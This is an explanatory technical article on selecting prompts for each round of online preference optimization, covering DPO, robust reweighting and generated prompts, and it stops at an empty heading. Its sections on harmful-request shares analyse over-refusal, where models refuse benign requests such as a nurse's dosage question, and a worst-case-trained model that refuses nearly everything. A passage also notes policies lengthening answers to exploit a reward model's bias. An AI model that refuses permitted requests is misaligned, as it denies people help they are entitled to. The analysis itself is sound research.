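# Choosing prompts for each round of online preference optimization

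## The training loop and where prompts enter it

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually to imitate example answers that people wrote. But good example answers are expensive, and qualities like politeness, tone or safety rarely come down to one correct response. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In their example, a user asks whether a model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that political offices change hands. The user prefers the second, and nobody has to write an ideal reply. These methods are usually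 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the feedback now often comes from another model.

In online preference optimization, the model answers a batch of prompts, a judge compares the answers to each prompt, the model trains on the comparisons, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The training algorithms don't specify how to choose the prompts for each batch.

### One round, step by step

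The policy is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. A round is one cycle of the training loop, and the prompt pool is the set of all prompts a round can draw from.

Take a team that is training a chat assistant with a pool of 60,000 prompts and has time for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. These sizes match a recipe that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published for open-source developers. Suppose also that the pool contains 45,000 everyday questions and writing tasks, 14,400 mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and 600 requests that are harmful or look harmful. A round then goes like this:

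1. The team draws 20,000 prompts from the pool.
2. The current policy answers each prompt several times. These are on-policy responses, because they come from the model as it now stands. Dong and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, at two different settings for randomness, which makes 320,000 responses a round.
3. A judge turns the responses into preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Dong and colleagues scored all 16 responses, paired the best with the worst, and threw the pair away if the two were identical.
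4. A training algorithm updates the policy on the pairs.
5. The updated policy takes over, and the team draws prompts again.

The judge in step 3 can be a person, a general-purpose language model or a reward model. A reward model learns from earlier human comparisons to give each response a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with score r₁ beats one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. The probability therefore depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, and about 95% for a gap of 3.

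For step 4, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The first part is the average score of the policy's responses. The rest is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, π_ref, normally the model before preference training. β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Opinions differ on how strong the penalty needs to be. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from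 Human Feedback*, set the weight at 0.001 for an early Anthropic assistant and suspected that they could have omitted the penalty.

Prompts enter this objective through 𝒟, the prompt distribution. The objective is an average over the prompts the team draws, weighted by how often it draws each one.

### The DPO loss

The older way to pursue the objective is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy answers, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that equation gives the reward implied by a policy,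 which is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Substituting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

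Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The left logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the reference model, and the right logarithm does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, scaled by β, is the margin. The function σ converts the margin into an implied probability that y_w is preferred to y_l, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

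If the policy starts out identical to the reference model, the margin is zero, the implied probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, the margin rises only to 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. A small β therefore leaves room for very large changes in these probabilities. This is less strange than it sounds, because they are probabilities of whole responses, often hundreds of words long.

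Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The effect is strongest for pairs the policy ranks incorrectly and small for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If neither response is better, the pair still produces an update toward whichever one was labeled as preferred. Prompts left out of the round don't contribute to the loss.

### Offline, iterative and online training

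The DPO loss does not require the responses to come from the current policy. In offline training, a team collects its pairs once, before the first update, and often takes the responses from other models. In iterative training, as in the 60,000-prompt case, it collects a new batch of pairs each round from the latest policy. Fully online training samples new responses at every gradient step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe a loop in which each step draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks a large language model which is better, and applies the gradient.

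The argument for fresh responses is that the policy drifts during training, so after enough updates the stored pairs contain responses it would no longer give. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from Bai and colleagues' training run, in which responses had become, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely under the policy as under the initial model.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treated the three regimes as different values of one parameter, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO at several values. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, and its length-adjusted win rate on the open-ended instructions in AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge.

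| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no DPO | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | not run | 78.7% |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional refreshing gave nearly all of the gain. In the 60,000-prompt case, one pass over 20,000 pairs at 128 pairs per update takes about 156 updates, so even a modest iterative recipe refreshes less often than every setup in the table except offline training. Whether this hurts performance much probably depends on the task, since refreshing every 100 updates was fine for mathematics but unworkable for open-ended instructions with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues chose.

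Human raters also favored online DPO. When Guo and colleagues had raters compare summaries from online and offline DPO, the raters preferred the online model's summary in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest.

The advantage comes from more than the number of pairs. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics and reached 73.1% accuracy after one round. Doubling the number of pairs in that round raised accuracy to 74.8%, while a second round with responses from the updated model raised it to 78.0%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found no significant gain from extra passes over the first batch of pairs. Over three successive rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% to 50.5%,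 with a penalty on long answers from the second round on.

Offline training did better in at least one study. In *CroCo* (2026), which examines preference tuning across languages, offline DPO climbed to roughly 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and held there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout. The paper's explanation is that training against an external reward model's live scores amplifies that model's biases. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar effect, with responses growing longer because their reward model favoured length. But online training still won by a wide margin in their experiments, even though their reward model was also external, so the use of an external reward model can't be the whole explanation. How well the particular reward model scores responses on the particular task may matter more.

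### Three costs

Each prompt in a round takes computing time to generate responses, then labels for those responses, then more computing time for gradient updates. A prompt can require the first two without leading to an update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics training, the sampled answers were all right or all wrong for roughly half of the prompts in each batch, so the team generated and checked those answers but could not form a preference pair to train on.

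Which cost dominates depends on the judge. With people as judges, it is the labels. If annotators had to rank all 16 responses to every prompt in the 60,000-prompt case, they would read 320,000 responses a round. Even a single comparison per prompt means 20,000 judgments, and for scale, Bai and colleagues' weekly-updated models yielded 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks. Under those conditions it makes sense to generate freely and be choosy about what to label. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses per prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs, and let the current policy's own probabilities determine which pair was worth an annotator's time. This is a form of active learning, in which the model's current state decides what to label next. (Their annotator was itself a reward model standing in for human experts,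 so the saving in human effort is an extrapolation.)

A reward model can label responses much faster than the policy can write them, because scoring a finished response takes a single pass through the network, while writing one takes a pass for every token, or word fragment. Generation is therefore the step to speed up. *OPTune* (2024) reports saving 30 to 50% of generation time by regenerating fewer responses, and *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes generating new responses while the policy is still training on earlier ones. A reward model's labels can also be worse. Guo and colleagues point out that the model is trained on older responses and then scores those of a policy that has since moved away from them.

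### What a team has to decide

Early RLHF teams mostly took their prompts from preference data. In Bai and colleagues' project, crowdworkers typed messages to an assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers extracted 137,000 prompts from this data to train the policy, and added 369,000 that a large language model wrote after seeing about ten good human examples. The policy learned about equally efficiently from both kinds, so they combined them. At one stage, some 20 prolific crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the preference data, so the prompt distribution largely reflected what a small group of people chose to ask. Guo and colleagues also took their prompts from existing preference datasets.

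Inherited prompts can also confound experiments. Bai and colleagues compared a policy trained on their original data with one trained on an equally large mixture that included data from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which Bai and colleagues rightly took as evidence for online training. But each policy also took its human-written prompts from its own dataset, so both the prompts and the responses differed, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

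A team planning its rounds must first decide whether the next batch will contain new prompts, old ones or ones written for the purpose. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) split a collection of 790,000 mathematics problems into parts and used around 160,000 per round. With a smaller collection, it reused every prompt in every round until the gains stopped. It also describes mixing new prompts with the original ones. Pang and colleagues used the same prompts in all four of their rounds, and contrast this with the Self-Rewarding method, which creates new prompts each time.

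The team also has to decide which prompts to favour. A random draw is as likely to pick a prompt that the policy always answers well as one on which its answers vary widely, although a method that learns from differences between answers can learn more from the second. A random draw of 20,000 from the 60,000-prompt pool would include about 200 of the 600 harmful or harmful-looking requests, or 1% of the round, and the team has to judge whether that is enough for such rare requests.

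The mix of pairs can differ from the mix of prompts, so the overall mix also needs checking after the draw. The same random draw would contain about 4,800 mathematics and coding problems, 24% of the round. If half of them yielded no pair, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics training, and all the remaining prompts yielded one each, mathematics and coding would make up only about 14% of the pairs that update the policy.

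## Why the choice of prompts changes the trained model

The training objective is an average over prompts, but in an idealized setting, changing how often each prompt appears would not change the final model. If a policy could handle every prompt independently and trained until it could improve no further, it would end up the same whether harmful requests made up 1% or 30% of its training prompts. Real training departs from this ideal in four ways, and each makes the choice of prompts for a round matter.

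### The best policy for each prompt

Write p(x) for the share of training prompts that are x. The KL-penalized objective is then a weighted sum with one term per prompt:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\,J_x(\pi),\qquad J_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)-\beta\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The exact solution that DPO starts from is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

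where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that this is the best policy for prompt x, rearrange it for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute the result for r in J_x. The term that depends on the prompt alone is β log Z(x), and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big]$$

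The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy for x. It depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on p(x). Multiplying J_x by a positive number changes how much the prompt counts, but the same policy still maximizes J_x. If every p(x) is positive and the policy's response distribution can vary independently for each prompt, a single policy can maximize every J_x at once, and the prompt frequencies do not affect which policy is best.

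Liu and colleagues describe RLHF in statistical terms by treating the prompt as a covariate, the x-variable of a regression. If the fitted curve can take any shape, extra data in one region doesn't change the best fit in another. If the curve has to be a straight line, it does, because the line shifts to fit the regions with the most data.

### Where the ideal fails

**Prompts that never appear.** When p(x) is zero, the objective has no term for x, so the policy's response to x doesn't affect it. A policy with separate parameters for every prompt would keep the reference model's behavior on x. Almost everything people ask a deployed model falls into this case, since users rarely type a training prompt word for word. Training is useful only because its effects carry over from one prompt to another, which the ideal assumes does not happen.

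Because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update on one prompt also changes the responses to others. The policy usually can't bring every KL term to zero, so training minimizes their sum, weighted by the prompt frequencies p(x). When lowering one prompt's term raises another's, the balance between them depends on how often each prompt appears.

In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with offline DPO on a helpfulness dataset and a safety dataset. When they pooled the data, so that each dataset counted in proportion to its size, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.9%, below the 8.6% it had before preference training. When they drew equally from the two datasets, the win rate was 15.5%. The score on Toxigen, a test of toxic output, was above 99.9% both times, so pooling reduced helpfulness with almost no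 gain in safety. But equal shares did worse on coding when the model was trained on a helpfulness, a safety and a coding dataset. Accuracy on the HumanEval programming test was 38% with equal shares and 55% with pooled data.

Prompt frequencies also determine how quickly the policy approaches each optimum, which matters because training has a finite number of updates. Suppose two kinds of prompt share no parameters, and the team uses plain gradient ascent with small steps. If one kind makes up 1% of prompts, the policy needs thirty times as many steps to move a given distance toward that kind's optimum as it would if the kind made up 30%. *PiKE* (2025), a paper on data mixing for multitask learning, analyzes a toy problem with two tasks that don't interfere. Even there, the best mix depends on the size and noise of each task's gradient, so it changes during training.

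DPO may have no optimum. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, without limit, so the policy shifts a little more each time the prompt is used. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) shows that allowing for a 5% chance that the label is wrong gives the margin a finite target of about 2.9. Ordinary DPO has no such target, so how often a prompt is used matters throughout training.

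**The reward model may be accurate on only some prompts.** On the others, the policy may converge to the wrong optimum. The optimum depends on exp(r/β), so an error of 1 in the gap between two responses' scores multiplies the odds between them by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Training on more prompts from a region where the reward model is wrong will bring the policy closer to the wrong optimum.

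Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared separately trained reward models with the implicit reward computed from a DPO-trained policy. The two were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Both were less accurate on other data, and the implicit reward model got worse by more, with a mean drop in accuracy of 3% and a maximum of 7%. Lin and colleagues then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on prompts that neither reward model had trained on. The policy's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. This shows that a reward model's weakness on new prompts affects the policy trained with it. The experiment doesn't measure how much a better choice of prompts would have helped, because it varied the reward model and kept the prompts fixed.

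### A model that cannot tell requests apart

Suppose a model can comply with a request or refuse it. Complying has a reward of +1 on benign requests and −1 on harmful ones, and refusing always has a reward of 0. The reference model complies half the time, β is 0.5, and a share h of the training prompts is harmful.

If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of request, it has to use the same probability of complying for both. The average reward for complying is (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−1) = 1 − 2h. Since the reference model is evenly split, the formula for π\* gives a compliance probability of σ((1 − 2h)/β). If the model can distinguish them, it complies with probability σ(1/β) when the reward for complying is 1 and σ(−1/β) when it is −1.

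| Harmful share of prompts | Cannot distinguish: complies with any request | Can distinguish: complies with benign | Can distinguish: complies with harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 30% | 69% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 17% | 88% | 12% |

The last two columns hold for any h strictly between 0 and 1. (They stop short of 100% and 0% because of the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 they would be within a hundredth of a percentage point.)

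For the model that can't distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, raising the harmful share h from 1% to 30% reduces compliance with both by 19 percentage points. The drop in compliance with benign requests is over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Changing h can't make this model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more benign ones.

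Real models are somewhere in between. A model may easily distinguish a bread recipe from instructions for a pipe bomb but still treat a nurse's question about lethal doses like a poisoner's. The share of bomb requests among the training prompts then has little effect on how it answers bakers, while the share of poisoners' questions has a large effect on how it answers nurses. So prompt choice matters most where the model generalizes across requests it does not yet distinguish.

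The mix of prompts also affects whether the model learns to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. In the example, moving from one shared probability to two separate ones raises the objective by about 0.008 when 1% of prompts are harmful and by about 0.18, more than twenty times as much, when 30% are. A team might therefore train on far more harmful requests than it expects from users, while still wanting the finished model to comply with benign requests just as often as before.

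### Average and worst-case performance

The objective so far has been an average. A team that wants the best average over its users' requests would naturally start by training on prompts in about the proportions in which users send them. Another team may care more about the kind of request its model handles worst, for instance because one dangerous answer does more harm than many mediocre ones. In principle these aims needn't conflict. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, prove that π\* also maximizes the objective for the worst-off group of prompts. This is because, as explained above, π\* is best for each prompt separately, so no other policy can do better for any group.

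The conflict appears once the model has to compromise. For the model that can't distinguish harmful from benign requests, three reasonable aims lead to three different training mixes. The rewards in this table leave out the KL penalty.

| Aim | Harmful share to train on | Compliance | Average reward if 1% of users' requests are harmful | Reward on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average in use | 1% | 88% | 0.86 | −0.88 |
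| Smallest worst-case regret | 50% | 50% | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Best worst-group objective | 100% | 12% | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The model in the bottom row is the most cautious and the least useful. No model can earn a positive reward on harmful requests, so they are always the lowest-scoring group. A method that uses only raw scores concentrates entirely on these requests and produces a model that refuses nearly everything.

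Regret avoids this by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best achievable for each kind of request. Refusing a benign request therefore counts as a failure too, and an even mix minimizes the largest shortfall. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say a prompt generator should match the distribution of user requests if the team knows it. If the team doesn't, they propose minimizing the worst-case regret. Nobody knows the best policy during training, so they estimate regret from sampled responses, as the gap between the highest reward and either the average or the lowest.

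### Distributionally robust preference optimization

The formal treatment of the worst-case aim is distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over P, the distribution of the training comparisons. The robust version minimizes the largest average loss over all distributions Q within some distance ρ of P:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big]$$

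One can picture an adversary who shifts the data toward whatever the policy does badly, where ρ limits the size of the shift. When ρ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

In the version closest to prompt selection, the adversary may only change the shares of named groups, such as topics, tasks or populations of users. Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm samples a comparison and raises the weight of its group by an amount that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and multiplies the gradient by the group's weight. It also corrects for group size so that small groups aren't disadvantaged. In synthetic tests it performed better than a simpler method that only corrects for size, especially when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. On survey answers from five countries, with the country named in each prompt, it improved loss and accuracy for the worst-off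 group compared with the non-robust method. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and they offer a variant that blends the worst-case loss with the average.

Weighting groups by raw loss gives too much weight to those with noisy labels, because their loss stays high however long the model trains on them. Corrado and colleagues address this in AutoMixAlign by using excess loss, which is closely related to regret. They first train a specialist model on each dataset alone, then train the general model with more emphasis on whichever dataset has the largest gap between the general model's loss and the specialist's. A comparison stops counting once the general model does as well on it as the specialist. The table gives the average score across the benchmarks for each combination of tasks.

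| Tasks | Pooled by size | Equal shares | AutoMixAlign, reweighting | AutoMixAlign, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

The adaptive methods scored highest each time, though by less than a point where equal shares already worked. Their main benefit is protection against picking the wrong fixed mix, and they take roughly as much compute as two DPO runs.

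Reweighting draws equally from every dataset and scales the gradients, while resampling changes how much it draws from each. In a test with one large safety dataset and ten small coding datasets, reweighting took only one example in eleven from the safety data, and its non-toxicity score never passed 90%. Resampling soon reached almost 100%. In an online round, this favors applying the worst-case objective when drawing the prompts, to avoid spending compute on responses that will barely affect training.

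The evidence from online training comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and there are no preference labels. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped problems by how often the current policy had recently solved them and gave more weight to groups with a high average loss. For models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of eight answers was right was 9 to 13% higher than with uniform weights. The method improved overall accuracy even though it was designed for the worst group. The most likely explanation is that the number of updates is limited and uniform training uses many of them on problems the model can already solve.

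Other methods don't need groups. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) let the adversary move up to a fraction ρ of the weight within each batch. In practice, it moves weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on one collection of comparisons and tested it on others. With DPO, its score on MT Bench, a set of conversation tasks, rose from 61.1 to 64.4 at ρ = 0.4. Its score on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness barely changed at most settings, but fell from 69.2 to 64.5 at ρ = 1.

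The robust reward models were more sensitive to the budget ρ. Their average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, then fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at 1. With a budget of 1, each batch trains the model only on its worst comparison, which may well be mislabeled. The right budget evidently depends on what is being trained, and a team can't know it without testing on data unlike its training set.

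In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the adversary change prompts, responses and labels together. They are mainly concerned that users' preferences differ from the annotators', and their robust methods outperformed DPO when the test reward differed from the training reward. Jian and Yang instead set separate budgets for changes to the shares of groups, the prompts within a group, and the labels. For prompts, their method shifts each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on the shifted version.

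They tested this on a dataset of emotional texts, divided into six groups. After words in the prompts were replaced with synonyms, a far milder change than a new kind of request, a model of half a billion parameters had an accuracy on the worst group of 77.0% with DPO, 82.6% with their own method and 82.2% with one of Xu and colleagues' methods. Reweighting groups alone barely helped, even when the shares of the groups changed (76.8%, against 76.2% for DPO), while nudging the prompts alone reached 80.4%. On a slightly larger model, Xu and colleagues' method did worse than DPO on the worst group after the same change in shares, 80.9% against 83.4%.

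Researchers also disagree about whether robustness to prompts is worth having in online training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the adversary should control only the labels, because iterative DPO keeps refreshing its prompts and responses, which reduces uncertainty about them, whereas disagreement in human preferences persists however much data a team collects. The argument is convincing for responses, which change with every update, but it holds for prompts only if the new ones include kinds of request that the earlier ones missed. A team that redraws from the same 60,000 prompts gets new responses with the same gaps in coverage, and reweighting can't fill those gaps because the set contains no examples of the missing requests.

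## New, repeated or generated prompts

Suppose the team with the 60,000-prompt pool draws 20,000 prompts at random for each of three rounds. On average, about 2,200 prompts will appear in all three rounds and about 17,800 in none, including roughly 180 of the 600 harmful or harmful-looking requests. If the team instead splits the pool into three parts and uses one part per round, every prompt is used exactly once. The team could also use the same 20,000 prompts each time, mix old prompts with new ones, or generate prompts that the pool doesn't contain. Published recipes use all of these methods, but few experiments compare them directly.

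### Published schedules

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* reports results for the three schedules described earlier, two on mathematics problems (from the NuminaMath and MathScale collections) and one on programming problems. For each schedule, the table gives the model's accuracy before the first round and after every round, on the MATH test for mathematics and the APPS test for programming.

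| Schedule | Model | Accuracy before and after each round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New part each round (NuminaMath) | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0, 55.9, 56.6, 57.0, 57.4, 57.8 |
| Same prompts each round (MathScale) | Mathstral-7B | 66.7, 67.8, 68.6, 68.2 |
| Old prompts plus a new collection (programming) | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 17.4, 18.0, 19.1 |

The gains lasted longest with new prompts, but they still shrank from 0.9 points in the first round to 0.4 in each of the last three. The table doesn't show which schedule is best, because the models and problems also differ. The schedules were chosen mostly for practical reasons. Training on all of NuminaMath in one round would have let the policy drift too far from the model that wrote the responses. MathScale, with 300,000 problems, was small enough to use in full, and good programming problems were too scarce to use only once.

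The paper offers two explanations for why gains flatten on a fixed set. First, as the policy improves, more problems get only correct answers, while the hardest still get none. Neither kind yields a preference pair, so fewer useful problems remain. Second, the labels stop improving. In programming, the policy's majority vote supplied the expected outputs for the test cases, and the share of correct test cases rose from 62.7% to 66.8% after one round and then stayed there. New problems help with the shortage of useful prompts but don't improve the labels.

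*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training, compares used and unused prompts more directly. DPO worked better as the number of unique prompts grew. Prompts that the model had not seen in supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, did slightly better than prompts reused from that stage, and the best mix contained both. This is only indirect evidence about reusing prompts across rounds, because training a model to imitate an answer differs from training it on comparisons between its own answers. Still, the results give a team little reason to discard used prompts.

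### How eva generates prompts

A team that runs out of new prompts can have a language model write more. Ye and colleagues developed a method called eva, which treats training as a game between a creator that supplies prompts and a solver, the policy, that answers them. (Others have used a similar game to generate adversarial prompts.) Most of their experiments trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model that could already follow instructions. They took 10,000 prompts per round from UltraFeedback, a collection written mostly by people, sampled six responses to each, and had a reward model score them. After an ordinary DPO round, the creator builds the next set of prompts in three steps:

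1. **Estimate.** Each prompt x gets a score equal to the gap between the rewards of its best and worst responses:

$$\mathrm{info}(x)=\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i)$$

2. **Sample.** The creator draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities in proportion to their scores. On any one draw, a prompt with a gap of 0.6 is six times as likely to come up as one with a gap of 0.1.
3. **Evolve.** A language model rewrites each drawn prompt four times. Some instructions make the prompt harder, for example by adding a constraint or a reasoning step, and others ask for a new prompt on a related subject.

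The next round's prompts are then 80% rewrites and 20% originals, or 8,000 and 2,000 in a set of 10,000. The rewrites can differ considerably from the original. One prompt in the paper asks for a distributed transaction manager in C#, and its fourth rewrite asks for a system to manage cloud services in Java.

The gap is the estimate of regret introduced earlier. If all six responses are good or all six are bad, the gap is small and the prompt is unlikely to be a seed for new ones. A large gap means that the policy can already give a good answer but doesn't do so reliably. The estimate misses prompts on which the policy could do much better but never has.

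### Old, human and generated prompts compared

Ye and colleagues started from the same policy, trained with one round of DPO, and compared several choices of prompts for the second round. Their main test was Arena-Hard, 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users' queries.

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% | 8.66 | 55.0% |
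| Old prompts with the largest gaps | 56.1% | 8.68 | 54.1% |
| Old prompts drawn in proportion to the gap | 55.3% | 8.69 | 54.2% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% | 8.64 | 55.7% |
| Rewrites of prompts drawn uniformly | 57.5% | 8.71 | 53.4% |
| Rewrites of prompts drawn by gap (eva) | 60.1% | 8.90 | 55.4% |

A second round on old prompts gained about 4 points on Arena-Hard. Rewrites of uniformly drawn prompts gained about 6, while new human prompts and eva's rewrites each gained more than 8. Some of that difference may come from the number of prompts, because the runs on old prompts used only the selected subset, by default a quarter of the 10,000, while the others used a full-sized set. A fairer comparison would repeat all 10,000 old prompts with new responses. However, Ye and colleagues report that performance from longer training on a fixed set levelled off below eva's. They suspect the cause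 is a loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn the longer it trains.

With DPO, generated prompts did about as well as human ones. The two win rates, 59.8% and 60.1%, differ by much less than the standard error, which is roughly two points for a win rate near 60% on 500 prompts. With three other offline training algorithms, eva scored 1.2, 3.1 and 6.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than new human prompts did. These results suggest that rewriting can replace a fresh batch of human prompts in this setting, at far lower cost.

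But on AlpacaEval, which contains more ordinary instructions, nothing in the second round made much difference, and all six rows are within 2.3 points of one another. Generated prompts helped most on a test of difficult prompts, and the rewriting instructions are mostly for making prompts harder. A separate model rated the complexity of the original prompts at 2.90 out of 5, compared with 3.84 after one round of rewriting and 3.98 after three.

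The online version of eva rewrites prompts during training. Half of each small batch comes from the original prompts and half from a buffer of rewrites, which the method keeps replacing. With RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, training on 10,000 human prompts gave a win rate of 52.6% on Arena-Hard. Starting from those prompts, online eva reached 57.3% with the same total number of prompts and 62.4% with three times as many. Training on 60,000 human prompts gave 62.7%.

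### Which prompts to rewrite

Ye and colleagues also varied the score that decides which prompts to rewrite, and kept the rest of the method the same.

| Prompts favored for rewriting | Arena-Hard after the second round |
|---|---|
| Large gap between best and worst response | 60.1% |
| Large gap between best response and average | 60.0% |
| Large gap between best response and second best | 60.0% |
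| High mean reward | 58.5% |
| None (uniform) | 57.5% |
| Low mean reward | 56.7% |
| High variance of rewards | 54.8% |
| Small gap between best and worst response (inverted score) | 52.3% |

The inverted score favors prompts on which all responses are about equally good, and rewriting those prompts left the policy's performance almost the same as after the first round. The three versions of the gap score gave nearly the same results, so the exact formula seems to matter little.

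The poor result for variance is harder to explain. Ye and colleagues found only a weak correlation between variance and the gap, and argue that variance misses differences in range. Yet the variance of any six scores is between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap, so the two measures should rank most prompts similarly. A more likely explanation is that variance weights prompts too unevenly. It grows with the square of the gap, so a prompt with six times the gap of another gets around 36 times the weight, and the draw favors a small group of prompts much more strongly than it would if weighted by the gap. Chance could also explain part of the result, as these appear to be single runs. This evidence is too weak to rule out variance as a measure of usefulness.

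Other parts of the method mattered less. Selecting the prompts with the largest gaps, without any randomness, and having the creator rewrite them gave 59.5%. Results across four sets of rewriting instructions ranged from 57.2%, with instructions that produced varied prompts of similar length to the originals, to 60.6%, with instructions that asked for more complexity.

### The generated set drifts

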